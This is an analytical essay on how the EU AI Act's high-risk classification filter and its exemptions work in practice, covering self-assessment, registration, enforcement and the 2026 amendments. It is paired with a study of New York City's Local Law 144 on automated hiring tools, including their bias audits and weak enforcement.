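The table treats each tool separately. Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the Commission would assess the tools as one system if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, and an exempt module would lose its exemption. The same applies to AI agents that work together through linked actions, so a single agent that translates the application, summarizes the file and flags possible fraud would be high-risk as a whole.

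Under paragraph 76, procedural and preparatory functions that are "genuinely separable" can be linked to a high-risk system and stay exempt, provided they do not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of a case. The law firm Gowling WLG writes that splitting a system into modules will not avoid the high-risk tier, which is right for a system whose parts work together on the decision but leaves out this exception.

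How the office connects its tools therefore affects which ones are exempt. If the fraud detector reads the translated application, the translation tool contributes to a high-risk output and should lose its exemption. If the detector uses only figures from the original form, and the translation goes only to the case handler, there is a good case that the translation tool is separable. The allocation tool can keep its exemption if it runs independently and the fraud detector does not use its output.

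The medical summary is harder to classify. It may have no technical connection to the fraud detector, but the case handler reads the summary alongside the flag. If the summary leaves out the reason for a gap in treatment, the flag could look more convincing, and the two tools would then jointly influence the decision. The Commission's wording about "joint outputs" could cover this, but its example of the exempt medical summary suggests that it had in mind a tool used by itself.

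A company that sells translation software must classify it before selling it, but may not know what customers will connect it to. A public office that buys the software knows about the connections but may never have thought of itself as building an AI system. The combined-system rule works best when one supplier sells the whole package. It is least certain when an office assembles its own from separately purchased parts, as public offices commonly do.

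### Exemptions that depend on someone checking

The Commission does not let a provider exempt a system simply by adding a human step, but two of the exemptions in the benefits office rely on one. The conversation summary is exempt "in so far as" the case handler is present and able to check it, and the medical summary is exempt partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports.

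These positions can be reconciled. Under paragraph 71, human involvement can count as evidence that a task is procedural or preparatory. A tool that recommends refusing a benefit does more than prepare the assessment, even if an official signs off on it. A summary makes no recommendation, so a human check can be one of several reasons to consider it minor. On this reading, an exemption may require human checking, but that check is never enough on its own.

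Even so, the basis for the exemption is weak. The provider classifies the medical summary tool by its intended purpose, so it can support the exemption before anyone has used the product by instructing case handlers to consult the reports. But an office buys such a tool because reading forty pages takes too long, and the tool saves little time if case handlers still read all the reports. If they do not read them all, one of the reasons for the exemption no longer holds.

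The exemption also depends on human oversight that the Act stops requiring once a system is exempt. The Act's oversight rules apply to high-risk systems, so once a provider exempts its summary tool, they no longer require the provider to design it for effective checking or the office to make sure that checking happens. Data protection law may still restrict a decision if human involvement becomes a formality, but the involvement of a case handler who reads the summary carefully and never opens the reports is more than a formality.

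The exemption is easier to justify for the conversation summary, because the case handler heard the applicant and may notice if something is missing. The case handler can only discover an omission from the summary of the medical reports by reading the originals. The Commission does not say how much of the originals counts as "the relevant information", and a case handler who uses the summary to decide which pages are relevant will not find what it left out.

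The exemption for summaries is also hard to reconcile with the visa example, in which software loses its exemption if it hides documents or labels them less useful. A summarizer applies the same kind of filter to every sentence and leaves most of them out. The visa officer can still open a document labelled "less useful", but the Commission does not accept that as a defence. It is therefore hard to defend the exemption for summaries on the ground that the tool only shortens documents that remain available.

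In its recruitment examples, the Commission looks beyond formal human review. One example is a background-check tool that rates job applicants as low, medium or high risk. A person formally reviews the results, but in practice the ratings heavily influence who advances, so the tool materially influences the outcome. Similarly, the judges in SCHUFA asked what lenders did with a low score. If the Commission applied the same reasoning to summaries, the exemption would depend on whether officials return to the source documents, and providers would need evidence of whether they do.

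### What the profiling rule leaves

The background-check tool also profiles applicants, which rules out the exemption even for a tool that meets one of the four conditions. The Commission counts processing as profiling only if it includes some form of prediction, assessment or judgment about a person.

Nearly any tool that assesses individuals counts as profiling. A credit score predicts whether somebody will repay, and a CV ranking judges whether they suit a job. These tools would mostly fail the four conditions for exemption anyway, because they evaluate the case. The profiling rule mainly makes that result more certain by preventing a provider from arguing that a score is merely preparatory because it has little weight in the final decision.

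The Commission's examples are consistent with this. The Commission lists five exempt tools for recruitment and four for public benefits, none of which is meant to evaluate a person. It lists no exempt tools for credit. The credit tools that are not high-risk fall outside Annex III to begin with. Loan-pricing tools are an example, unless they also assess the applicant's credit.

The profiling rule has its most surprising effect on the condition for decision patterns. Software that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading may protect pupils from unfair marks, but it may also evaluate the teacher's performance. If this counts as profiling, the exemption is unavailable for the example that legislators gave in Recital 53. The Commission avoids this problem in its own examples. It exempts a hiring audit that uses anonymized data and a tool that checks benefits decisions without evaluating staff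 performance.

A school could try to keep its tool exempt by having it check only whether a mark is unusual, without drawing conclusions about the teacher. The distinction would be slight in a small school with one chemistry teacher, because any chemistry mark the tool flagged would be one that teacher gave.

Despite the profiling rule, the filter still matters for common tools such as those for translation, scheduling and document sorting. Many of these would otherwise be high-risk because the Commission interprets the listed uses so broadly. But the filter is almost irrelevant for tools that assess individuals. The difficult cases are tools that select or condense information about a person without openly assessing them. Asking software to "summarize these reports" probably does not involve profiling, but asking it to "summarize what these reports show about her ability to work" comes much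 closer. A user can turn the first request into the second by typing a few more words.

### The dispute over having a filter

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified every system with a use listed in Annex III as high-risk. In December 2022 the Council proposed excluding systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Parliament's June 2023 text instead classified a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. Providers that thought their systems did not pose such a risk would have had to notify an authority. Negotiators agreed on the four conditions and the profiling rule at the end of 2023.

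Companies have a strong argument for some exemption. Annex III describes uses in broad terms, so without one, an interview scheduler could face the same duties as software that rejects candidates. That would cost money and protect people very little. It could also encourage employers to keep older, worse software or avoid buying harmless tools.

The argument for a wider filter is that the four conditions do not cover every low-risk tool. For example, software that can only approve benefits and sends every other application to a person is high-risk because it evaluates eligibility, even though most applicants could only gain from it. A system that invites women to mammograms and checks whether they are eligible is high-risk for the same reason. If the paperwork leads a health authority to abandon the invitations, the Act will have made people worse off. A general test of significant risk,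 like the Parliament's, would let the provider explain why its tool is safe.

The Commission can answer that if the approval tool approves someone by mistake, the authority may later demand the money back, and a person who has spent it on rent may be worse off than if the authority had refused. Such cases make a wider filter difficult, because the provider would be judging whether its own product is harmless and may not think of harm that arises two years later in another department.

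Businesses have lobbied over the timing of the high-risk rules as well as their scope. IAPP reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses sought a two-year pause in enforcement, largely because guidance and standards were missing. Their argument supports the complaint that companies could not know how to use the filter, since the Commission published its examples less than three months before the original deadline for the high-risk rules.

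In September 2023, while legislators were still negotiating, more than a hundred civil society groups, including EDRi, objected to the filter and called for a return to the Commission's original approach. They argued that companies would decide whether the strict rules applied to them, that countries would interpret the exemption differently, and that authorities would lack the resources to check. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) later warned that without further guidance, the classification rules could lead to loopholes in practice.

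The draft guidelines address part of this criticism by making it hard to exempt tools that rank, score or recommend, which worried critics most. Providers still make the initial assessment of their own systems. The guidelines would also leave people affected by an exempt summary with less protection than people affected by a fraud flag, even if the summary had more influence on the official.

Abolishing the filter would close that gap, but the interview scheduler would then become high-risk too. Legislators could avoid this by rewriting Annex III more precisely, although they would have to anticipate each harmless use. A smaller change would keep the exemption for scheduling, filing and acknowledgement emails but remove it for summaries that officials base decisions on. The Commission could start by revising its medical summary example before it adopts the final guidelines.

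## How AI providers in the EU classify their own systems, and who checks

A provider can use the filter without anyone's permission. It decides that its system qualifies, writes down why, registers the system and starts selling it. An authority may examine that decision later, but it may never do so.

### The assessment file

Take a firm that sells benefits offices a tool for summarizing medical reports, which the draft guidelines would exempt. According to the European Commission, the firm's assessment should describe:

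- the system's intended purpose;
- why the system falls under Annex III in the first place;
- which of the four filter conditions applies, and why;
- why the system does not profile anyone.

The firm could write this assessment in an afternoon. It would explain that the tool condenses reports for case handlers, that evaluating eligibility for benefits is a listed use, and that the tool only does preparatory work and draws no conclusions about a claimant's ability to work. The firm must finish the assessment before putting the tool on the market, and must provide it on request to a market surveillance authority, a national body that enforces product rules.

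All four items concern what the firm intends. The Commission does not ask for an error rate, a test of what the summaries leave out or evidence that case handlers open the original reports. This follows from classifying systems before anyone has used them, but an inspector can therefore learn little about the tool's effect on decisions, even from a well-written file. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) recommends more precise and testable statements of intended purpose. For example, the firm might state that its summaries include every doctor's opinion on fitness for work, which an inspector could check against a sample of reports.

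The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a provider may disagree with their interpretation. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects authorities to start from the guidelines anyway, so a provider that departs from them would need carefully reasoned documentation.

The firm must also register its exempt tool in an EU database. The Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy a tool, to verify that the provider has used the exemption properly.

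### Inspection and fines

Under Article 80 of the Act, an authority that doubts a provider's use of the filter can evaluate the system and order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. If it finds that the provider misclassified the system to get around the rules, it can also fine the provider under Article 99. Lewis Silkin puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover. A provider that made an honest mistake can avoid a fine by correcting it in time.

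It was unclear for some time who would do the checking. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of open legal questions and the bodies that could answer them. The table lists no body in the row on checking self-assessments under the filter. Member states were slow to set up their authorities, and legislators later gave this as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

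*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gave part of the supervision of AI systems to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office has exclusive responsibility for most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. A recruitment assistant from a company that trains its own models would therefore come under the AI Office, while the same assistant from a start-up using a licensed model would come under a national authority.

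The AI Office can enter premises, question staff and order a company to give it access to a system. It can also fine a company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, which should include the duty to register an exempt tool.

It can also act on complaints, but complaints are unlikely to reveal a wrongly exempted tool. The Act does not require a benefits office to tell a claimant that exempt software summarized her medical reports. If the office refused her claim because the summary left out the most important report, she would see only the refusal.

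### Classifications that leave no file

A provider has to write this assessment and register the system only if it accepts that the system has a listed use and then claims the filter. A provider that believes its system has no listed use, or is not AI, does neither. Authorities can still challenge that view, but they have no register of such systems to start from, so whether they examine one depends largely on how the provider describes it.

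**General-purpose tools.** A chatbot can rank CVs even if its provider does not sell it for that purpose. Under paragraph 12 of the draft's general principles, the European Commission would read the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documents together to decide whether the provider has consistently ruled out high-risk uses. If the provider has not, the chatbot's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable.

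The Commission would ignore a ban on using the chatbot for hiring in the terms of service if the company's website features an employer that sorts CVs with it. If the website, manuals and sales material all rule out hiring, the chatbot can stay out of the high-risk tier even though some customers will use it for hiring anyway.

The Act places "reasonably foreseeable misuse" outside a system's intended purpose, so a provider can turn a foreseeable use into misuse by clearly forbidding it in all its documentation and marketing. This is fair to a provider that does not want customers for that use, and it would be excessive to make every chatbot high-risk because somebody could rank CVs with it. But paragraph 12 requires the provider's documents to be consistent and does not require it to block the use technically. The rule should catch providers that market carelessly, but it is less likely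 to catch one whose lawyers review all its marketing.

**Software said not to be AI.** To count as AI under the Act, a system must infer from its input how to generate its output. The Commission's guidelines on this definition exclude the logistic regression behind many credit scorecards, as well as certain other systems because of their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) points out that the guidelines do not define "limited capacity".

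The incentive to use simpler software has some benefit, because a bank can explain a scorecard with ten visible factors more easily than a neural network. Data protection law applies to both.

**Tools said to assess only companies.** The Commission would apply the credit entry to any tool intended to evaluate natural persons, even one that mostly scores companies, so a lender cannot avoid the entry by showing that its tool is used mainly on companies.

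Self-employed people are a harder case. The draft treats sole traders as natural persons, including in their commercial activity. Yet in one example, a credit tool for owners of unincorporated businesses does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. A self-employed electrician may have no other income, so a score based on her invoices and business account largely measures what she can repay. A provider could keep its tool outside the credit entry by limiting the data it uses, even if the scores determine whether people like her can borrow. The Commission also excludes assessments of a company owner's creditworthiness when they are made to back a loan to the company, because the company is the main beneficiary.

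The high-risk entries for public authorities cover a private firm only if it acts on an authority's behalf, meaning the authority delegates work to it or asks for its support in specific cases. A firm that acts voluntarily or to comply with a legal obligation is acting on its own behalf. In the Commission's example, an accounting firm uses AI because the law requires it to check for money laundering, so the system is not high-risk under the law enforcement entry.

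The Commission has a reasonable basis for this, since accountants have no police powers and did not agree to do police work. Still, the state has arranged the screening by statute instead of by contract. Either way, a client whom the software wrongly flags could be investigated.

### When a customer becomes the provider

If a provider excludes high-risk uses, any customer that uses the system for one anyway is responsible for doing so. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

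An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank CVs would meet the last of these conditions. Even with only forty staff, it would need a conformity assessment and technical documentation for software it did not build. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change for customer-service agents that answer questions and process refunds. Such an agent is mainly subject to transparency duties under the AI Act, but it becomes high-risk once a company integrates it into credit or insurance decisions. Nannini, Smith and colleagues recommend that providers start with a complete inventory of an agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This is sensible, but a provider cannot list connections that customers will add later.

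Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must give the new provider adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. The same disclaimer can therefore keep the chatbot company out of the high-risk tier and leave the employer without the information it needs to comply. For a small employer, this comes close to a ban on using the chatbot for hiring, but only if someone notices that use.

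Article 25 is least clear about small changes. If a recruiter once pastes three CVs into a chatbot, she has used it to select candidates, but it is doubtful that her employer has changed the product's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article.

It can also be hard to tell who made a substantial modification. In one of Ferrario's examples, a provider retrains a hospital's triage system every night while the hospital's engineers modify it through a technical interface. The provider insists it is still the same system, and many clinicians disagree. If the clinicians are right, someone has to work out whose changes made it a new system.

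### The 2026 amendments

Before the filter came into use, the Commission tried to abolish registration for exempt systems in its draft Digital Omnibus on AI of 19 November 2025. Providers would still have had to document their assessments, but there would have been no public list of exempt systems. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) compares the draft with the original Act.

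Registration is the only part of the procedure that outsiders can see. If it were abolished, an authority would have to find out some other way that a tool exists before it could ask for the file. The argument for abolishing it is that registering most exempt tools, such as interview schedulers, probably protects nobody.

Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty but reduced the information that providers must enter. Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March 2026, then replaced them on 16 June with a text agreed with the Council (European Parliament, 2026). In the preamble to the final law, legislators call registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability.

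The same law postponed the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legislators cited the missing national authorities and the late technical standards. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research service.

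Legislators also clarified that the grace period for products already on the market depends on when the provider first sold a unit of that type and model. A firm that sells one copy of a CV-ranking tool before the cut-off date can keep selling the same design to new customers for years without meeting the high-risk duties. A significant change to the design ends the grace period, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rule gives firms a reason to launch early and avoid changing the design, although few AI products stay unchanged for long.

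Because of the postponement, providers of Annex III systems have no high-risk duties to avoid until December 2027, so the public record of exemptions should be empty or nearly empty until then. Even after that, it will leave out tools whose providers maintain that they have no listed use, and it may never include products already on sale. The number of registered exemptions will therefore show how many providers openly used the filter, but not how many influential systems stayed in the light tier.

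The boundary may also move again. The Commission must review the Annex III list every year. Subject to conditions in the Act, it can add or remove uses and modify the filter without a new law from Parliament and the Council.

### Mistakes made in good faith

Some providers will choose the wrong tier by mistake. In a 2023 review by the German initiative appliedAI, experts left nearly 40% of AI uses unclassified, but they were working from a draft of the Act. The final text and the Commission's examples have since settled some of the questions, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

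Schnitzer and colleagues studied practitioners at a company with more than 100,000 employees. They turned the Act's classification rules into an online questionnaire with explanations and examples. Eleven employees used it to classify their own AI projects while researchers watched, and another 67 used it alone.

Ten of the eleven observed employees answered a follow-up survey, and half agreed that they felt confident classifying a system with the tool. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 said they found particular questions difficult. Nine mentioned the question about whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment, which concerns AI in regulated products more than the uses in Annex III. In the observed sessions, people struggled most with systems that had many functions or were still in development. When asked about banned practices, several considered how somebody might misuse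 their system instead of what it was for, which often led them to misclassify it.

The study did not score participants' classifications against correct answers, so its results show where people hesitate but not how often they are right. The observed projects also differed from the disputed cases. They included factory automation, building ventilation and a chatbot about cybersecurity, and none concerned hiring, credit or benefits.

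Schnitzer and colleagues mention an earlier study by Hanif and colleagues that did focus on accuracy. It found early evidence that people without legal training can classify systems by following a decision tree, but it too relied on a draft of the Act. None of this research shows whether two providers would put the same tool in the same tier. A researcher could test that by giving identical product files to several compliance teams and a market surveillance authority.

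### When misclassification is cheaper

Genuine uncertainty about how to classify a system also helps providers who misclassify theirs on purpose, because an authority must distinguish an attempt to get around the rules from a reasonable mistake.

Suppose bringing a system into compliance costs €30,000 and the fine for misclassifying it is €500,000. A provider that considers only these two amounts will compare the compliance cost with the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Classifying correctly is cheaper only if that chance exceeds 30,000 ÷ 500,000, or 6%.

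The assumed cost is within the Commission's estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra costs per system for certain high-risk systems, which Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. Yew and colleagues cited estimates of up to €400,000. Most of the standards are still missing, so providers cannot be sure which figure is closer to what they will pay.

Article 99 caps the fine at the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover for large companies, and at the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies. A small firm with a turnover of €4 million could therefore pay at most €120,000.

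| Case | Compliance cost | Fine | Chance of being caught above which compliance is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | €30,000 | €500,000 | 6% |
| Commission's low estimate | €23,850 | €500,000 | 4.8% |
| Commission's high estimate | €40,400 | €500,000 | 8.1% |
| Highest estimate cited by Yew and colleagues | €400,000 | €500,000 | 80% |
| Small firm, maximum fine | €30,000 | €120,000 | 25% |
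| Large firm, fine of €15 million | €30,000 | €15,000,000 | 0.2% |

An inspection rate of 6% would be demanding for a new authority with thousands of products to supervise. If the chance of being caught is 1% a year, the cumulative chance reaches about 6% after six years.

The table also assumes that every provider that is caught pays the fine. In reality, one with a plausible file may only have to comply late. Let *C* be the compliance cost, *F* the fine, *p* the chance of being caught and *q* the chance that an authority which catches the provider also fines it. A provider that is caught must then pay *C* in any case, so classifying correctly is cheaper only if

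*p* × (*qF* + *C*) > *C*.

With the original figures, if the authority fines every provider it catches, the threshold is 5.7%, the share of misclassified systems it must catch before honesty becomes the cheaper choice. If it can rarely prove intent and so fines only one in ten of the providers it catches, the threshold in this example rises to 37.5%.

Many firms will not reason this way. Some will classify carefully because they want to obey the law, and others because a large customer asks to see the file. A provider that is caught may also lose contracts or have to redesign its product, and these losses could exceed the fine.

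For a firm that reasons this way, the chance of being caught also depends on which claim it makes. If it claims the filter, it must enter its tool in a public database, where an inspector can find it, but it does not have to enter anything if it says the tool has no listed use. The second claim may be safer financially even when the first would be easier to defend.

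## New York City's hiring law and the employers that published no audit

The EU's public register of exemptions will probably stay nearly empty until December 2027. But employers in New York City have had to classify their own hiring tools since July 2023, and some of the results are visible on their websites. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must obtain a bias audit every year and publish a summary. An employer publishes no summary if it decides its tool falls outside the law, uses no such tool, or ignores the law.

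### What the law requires

The city passed the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers a tool that uses machine learning or similar techniques, helps an employer make employment decisions, and "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decision-making.

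The tool must also produce a simplified output, such as a score, category, recommendation or ranking. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the example of ranking applicants by how well their cover letters match the job description. It excludes software that only transcribes an interview or converts a CV to another format. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) objected to this exclusion in a comment published on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), the page for the first draft of the rule. The NYCLU argued that transcription tools are known to have racial bias and that another tool might then score the faulty transcript.

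A filter that a recruiter writes by hand, such as one that rejects everyone without a degree, also seems to fall outside the law. The rule covers only tools for which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their relative importance.

The law protects only people who have applied for a specific job and employees whom the employer is considering for promotion. An employer can therefore use unaudited software to search a CV database and invite promising people to apply. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a civil rights group, criticised this limit because such tools increasingly determine who becomes a candidate.

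An independent auditor compares how often the tool advances people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group to get an impact ratio. In one of DCWP's examples, 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) advance, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

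American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and an employer doesn't have to do anything about a bad result except publish it, though other laws against discrimination still apply. In DCWP's example of a "culture fit" score, white applicants have a ratio of 0.58.

Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, although the employer need not provide one. The vendor that built the tool has no duty to audit it. The employer therefore decides whether the law applies, even though it usually rents the software and may know little about how it works.

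### How "substantially assist" became three situations

The law itself does not explain what it means to "substantially assist" a decision, as the National Law Review's *NYC Issues Proposed Rules for Its Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* points out. In September 2022, DCWP proposed to limit the phrase to three situations:

- the employer relies solely on the tool's output;
- the output is one of several criteria and has more weight than any other;
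- the employer uses the output to overrule or modify conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

Most of the narrowing happened in this first draft. In ordinary English, a tool can substantially assist a decision without being the most important part of it. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued in October 2022 that a tool with a weight of 40% might escape the law if another factor counted for as much, while a tool with a weight of 15% might be covered if every other factor counted for less. An employer could also give several tools the same weight. NYCLU described the simplest case, in which an employer uses two such tools and the law covers neither.

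ADP, a payroll and recruitment software company, welcomed the draft because it would confine the law to tools that are the primary factor in a decision and exempt "supplemental uses." An employer that glances at a skills tag along with ten other pieces of information probably shouldn't have to pay for an annual audit. But the draft's test was whether a tool ranked first among the criteria, and rank can be a poor measure of how much a tool affects the result.

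DCWP published a second draft in December 2022 and deleted the words "or modify" from the third situation. A score that moves somebody from third to twelfth place on a recruiter's list modifies the recruiter's conclusion but does not clearly overrule it. DCWP said it changed the definition "to ensure greater focus". The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) replied that employers could now evade the law by calling an output a recommendation, which staff would then approve automatically or hesitate to contradict.

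DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* includes similar predictions from others who wrote to the city in January 2023. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, expected employers to describe every use of a tool as part of a "holistic inquiry" in which no factor counted most. BABL AI, which audits algorithms, said employers very rarely used a tool in any of the three ways. For example, some interview software shows a candidate's computed personality scores beside their profile and other assessment results, so an employer could cite this other information to argue that the scores were neither the only factor nor the main one. BABL AI stands to gain from a broad definition, since more tools would need audits, but its description of the software is specific enough to take seriously.

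Business groups wanted the definition to stay narrow or become narrower. Workday's *Public Comments on Proposed Rule Amendments* (2023) commended DCWP for refining it and asked the department to keep the revision. The US Chamber of Commerce asked DCWP to delete the second and third situations, which would have limited the definition to sole reliance, and to exempt automated searches of CVs for skills or experience.

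DCWP's final rule of April 2023 did not go that far. It kept all three situations but did not restore "or modify", and it lists sorting CVs by keywords among the outputs that can fall under the law. It also widened the technical definition of machine learning. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, reports that Groves and colleagues later studied the public comments and highlighted the influence of industry lobbying on the definition of a covered tool.

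### A score that cuts 1,000 applicants to 100

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a company for ten identical jobs. A machine-learning tool scores them all, and the company invites the 100 with the highest scores to an interview. A panel then chooses the ten hires using a written formula that weights the interview at 40%, a work test at 30% and the original score at 30%.

| Stage | What the company considers | People rejected | Does this use meet the definition? |
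|---|---|---|---|
| First cut | Score only | 900 | Yes, because the company relies solely on the score |
| Final choice | Interview 40%, work test 30%, score 30% | 90 | No, because the interview has more weight |

The company needs an audit, even though it would conclude otherwise from its written formula alone. The rule defines screening as deciding whether a candidate should advance, and DCWP's guidance applies the law to screening at any point in the process. In one of the rule's examples, an employer that uses a tool only for early screening still needs an audit.

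The score has 30% of the written weight, but the company uses it alone to make 900 of the 990 rejections, or 91%. Because the company would have rejected 990 people whatever method it used, a better measure of the score's influence is how many of the ten jobs would have gone to other people without it.

Suppose the panel had interviewed and tested all 1,000 applicants and chosen ten without seeing the score. On average, nine of the ten would be among the 900 the company cut if the score had nothing to do with what the panel values, and none would be if it predicted the panel's choices perfectly. The company could estimate the real number by sending a random sample of low scorers to the panel.

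The company could take the tool outside the definition, at least formally, by changing how it makes the first cut. Suppose it adds ratings for experience and education, each out of 100, and weights them at 35% each and the score at 30%. The company would no longer rely solely on the score, the score would not be the heaviest criterion, and the company would not use it to overrule anything.

The score could still determine most of the ranking. Suppose most applicants have similar experience and education, so those two ratings have a standard deviation of only 4 points, while the score has one of 20. (The standard deviation measures how widely the values spread.) Multiplying each weight by the spread gives 0.30 × 20 = 6 for the score and 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 for each of the others. If the three are unrelated, their shares of the variation in the total are proportional to the squares of these numbers:

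6² ÷ (6² + 1.4² + 1.4²) = 36 ÷ 39.92 ≈ 90%.

The criterion with the lowest written weight therefore accounts for about 90% of the differences between applicants. DCWP could argue that such a score is "weighted more" in practice, but the rule does not specify how to measure weight, and the company's lawyers would point to the percentages in the formula.

Employers have good reasons to want an automated first screening. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, told the city that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in one year, about 29 for each, and that it needed data analytics to process them. With that many applications, most people's chances depend on the first screening, because the formula for the final choice affects only those who pass it.

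### What researchers found on employers' websites

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The study covers roughly the first five months of enforcement, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

Gerchick and colleagues give a slightly different count for the same study, 13 unique audit reports and 13 notices. Both counts could be correct if several employers posted the same report. This is plausible because the city lets employers that use the same tool share an audit under certain conditions.

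The 13 published reports were mostly reassuring, with 96% of their 386 impact ratios above 0.8. Vendors may have adjusted their tools to stay above that familiar threshold. Employers with worse results may also have kept them private or found a reason why the law did not apply, so the 96% figure may not be typical of hiring tools in the city.

Gerchick and colleagues ran a longer search, from July 2023 to early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking through careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports covering 116 separate audits. This is the most complete collection so far, but it is probably still an undercount. The city keeps no central register, some employers or auditors replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team could verify its data.

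They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, while an industry report put the share that use applicant tracking software at more than 98%. Comparing these figures overstates the gap, because some tracking software may do little more than store and sort applications, and some of these companies may have no jobs in New York. A fair comparison would need the number of companies that use scoring or ranking tools to fill jobs in the city, which nobody has published.

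Even the published audits can be hard to interpret. Applicants often do not state their sex or race, and the required calculations leave those people out. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.8. If the tool also rejected ten women who did not state their sex, the true ratio would be (40 ÷ 110) ÷ 0.5, or 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fall below the four-fifths threshold once they accounted for this missing data.

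### Why an employer might publish nothing

"Null compliance" is the study's term for a situation in which outsiders find no evidence that an employer complied but cannot tell whether it had to. The study lists seven possible explanations. The employer may:

- use no covered tool;
- use one without knowing about the law;
- have decided that its tool falls outside the definition;
- still be looking for an auditor;
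- have an audit but withhold it to reduce its legal risk;
- have sent its notices by email or post;
- have published the documents somewhere hard to find.

Only employers that decided their tool falls outside the law's definition would be evidence of a boundary gap, and neither study could count them. The study does show how easily a gap could arise. Two employers can use identical software but give it different amounts of influence, so that only one of them needs an audit. An applicant assessed by that software at both employers might be protected at only one.

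Judging by what lawyers, vendors and auditors have said, the most common argument for staying outside the law is that a recruiter sees the score alongside the CV and other information, no single factor counts most, and a person makes the decision. Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* concludes that the rule appears to let employers use a tool without an audit when its output falls outside the three situations. Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues worried that the law leaves so much room for interpretation that bad actors could comply in name only.

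None of this is direct evidence of employers' motives. Gibson Dunn describes what the rule permits, and the warnings from BABL AI and Sanford Heisler Sharp came before enforcement began.

Some employers may have stopped using covered tools. An employer that had already published an audit could take the summary down six months after last using the tool. A careers page with no audit could therefore belong to an employer that abandoned its software or to one that kept the software but rewrote its criteria. There are no good figures on how many employers did either.

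Others may have ignored the law or decided that publishing was too risky. The law sets penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day for 365 days), although the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit with a low impact ratio could help someone bring one. An employer that expects a bad result therefore has a reason not to commission an audit.

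The city could tell these cases apart by taking a random sample of employers that published no audit and asking them for their software contracts, their screening criteria and the number of applicants rejected at each stage.

### The State Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised DCWP's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

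*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that DCWP reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem. After that, the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

Two teams examined the same companies and reached very different results, which is better evidence of weak enforcement than a low count of published audits is. It is weaker evidence about the definition. The 17 potential problems are not necessarily 17 companies or 17 confirmed violations. The blog post also describes the reviews as checks of audits that companies had posted. If that is right, the sample left out employers that had posted none.

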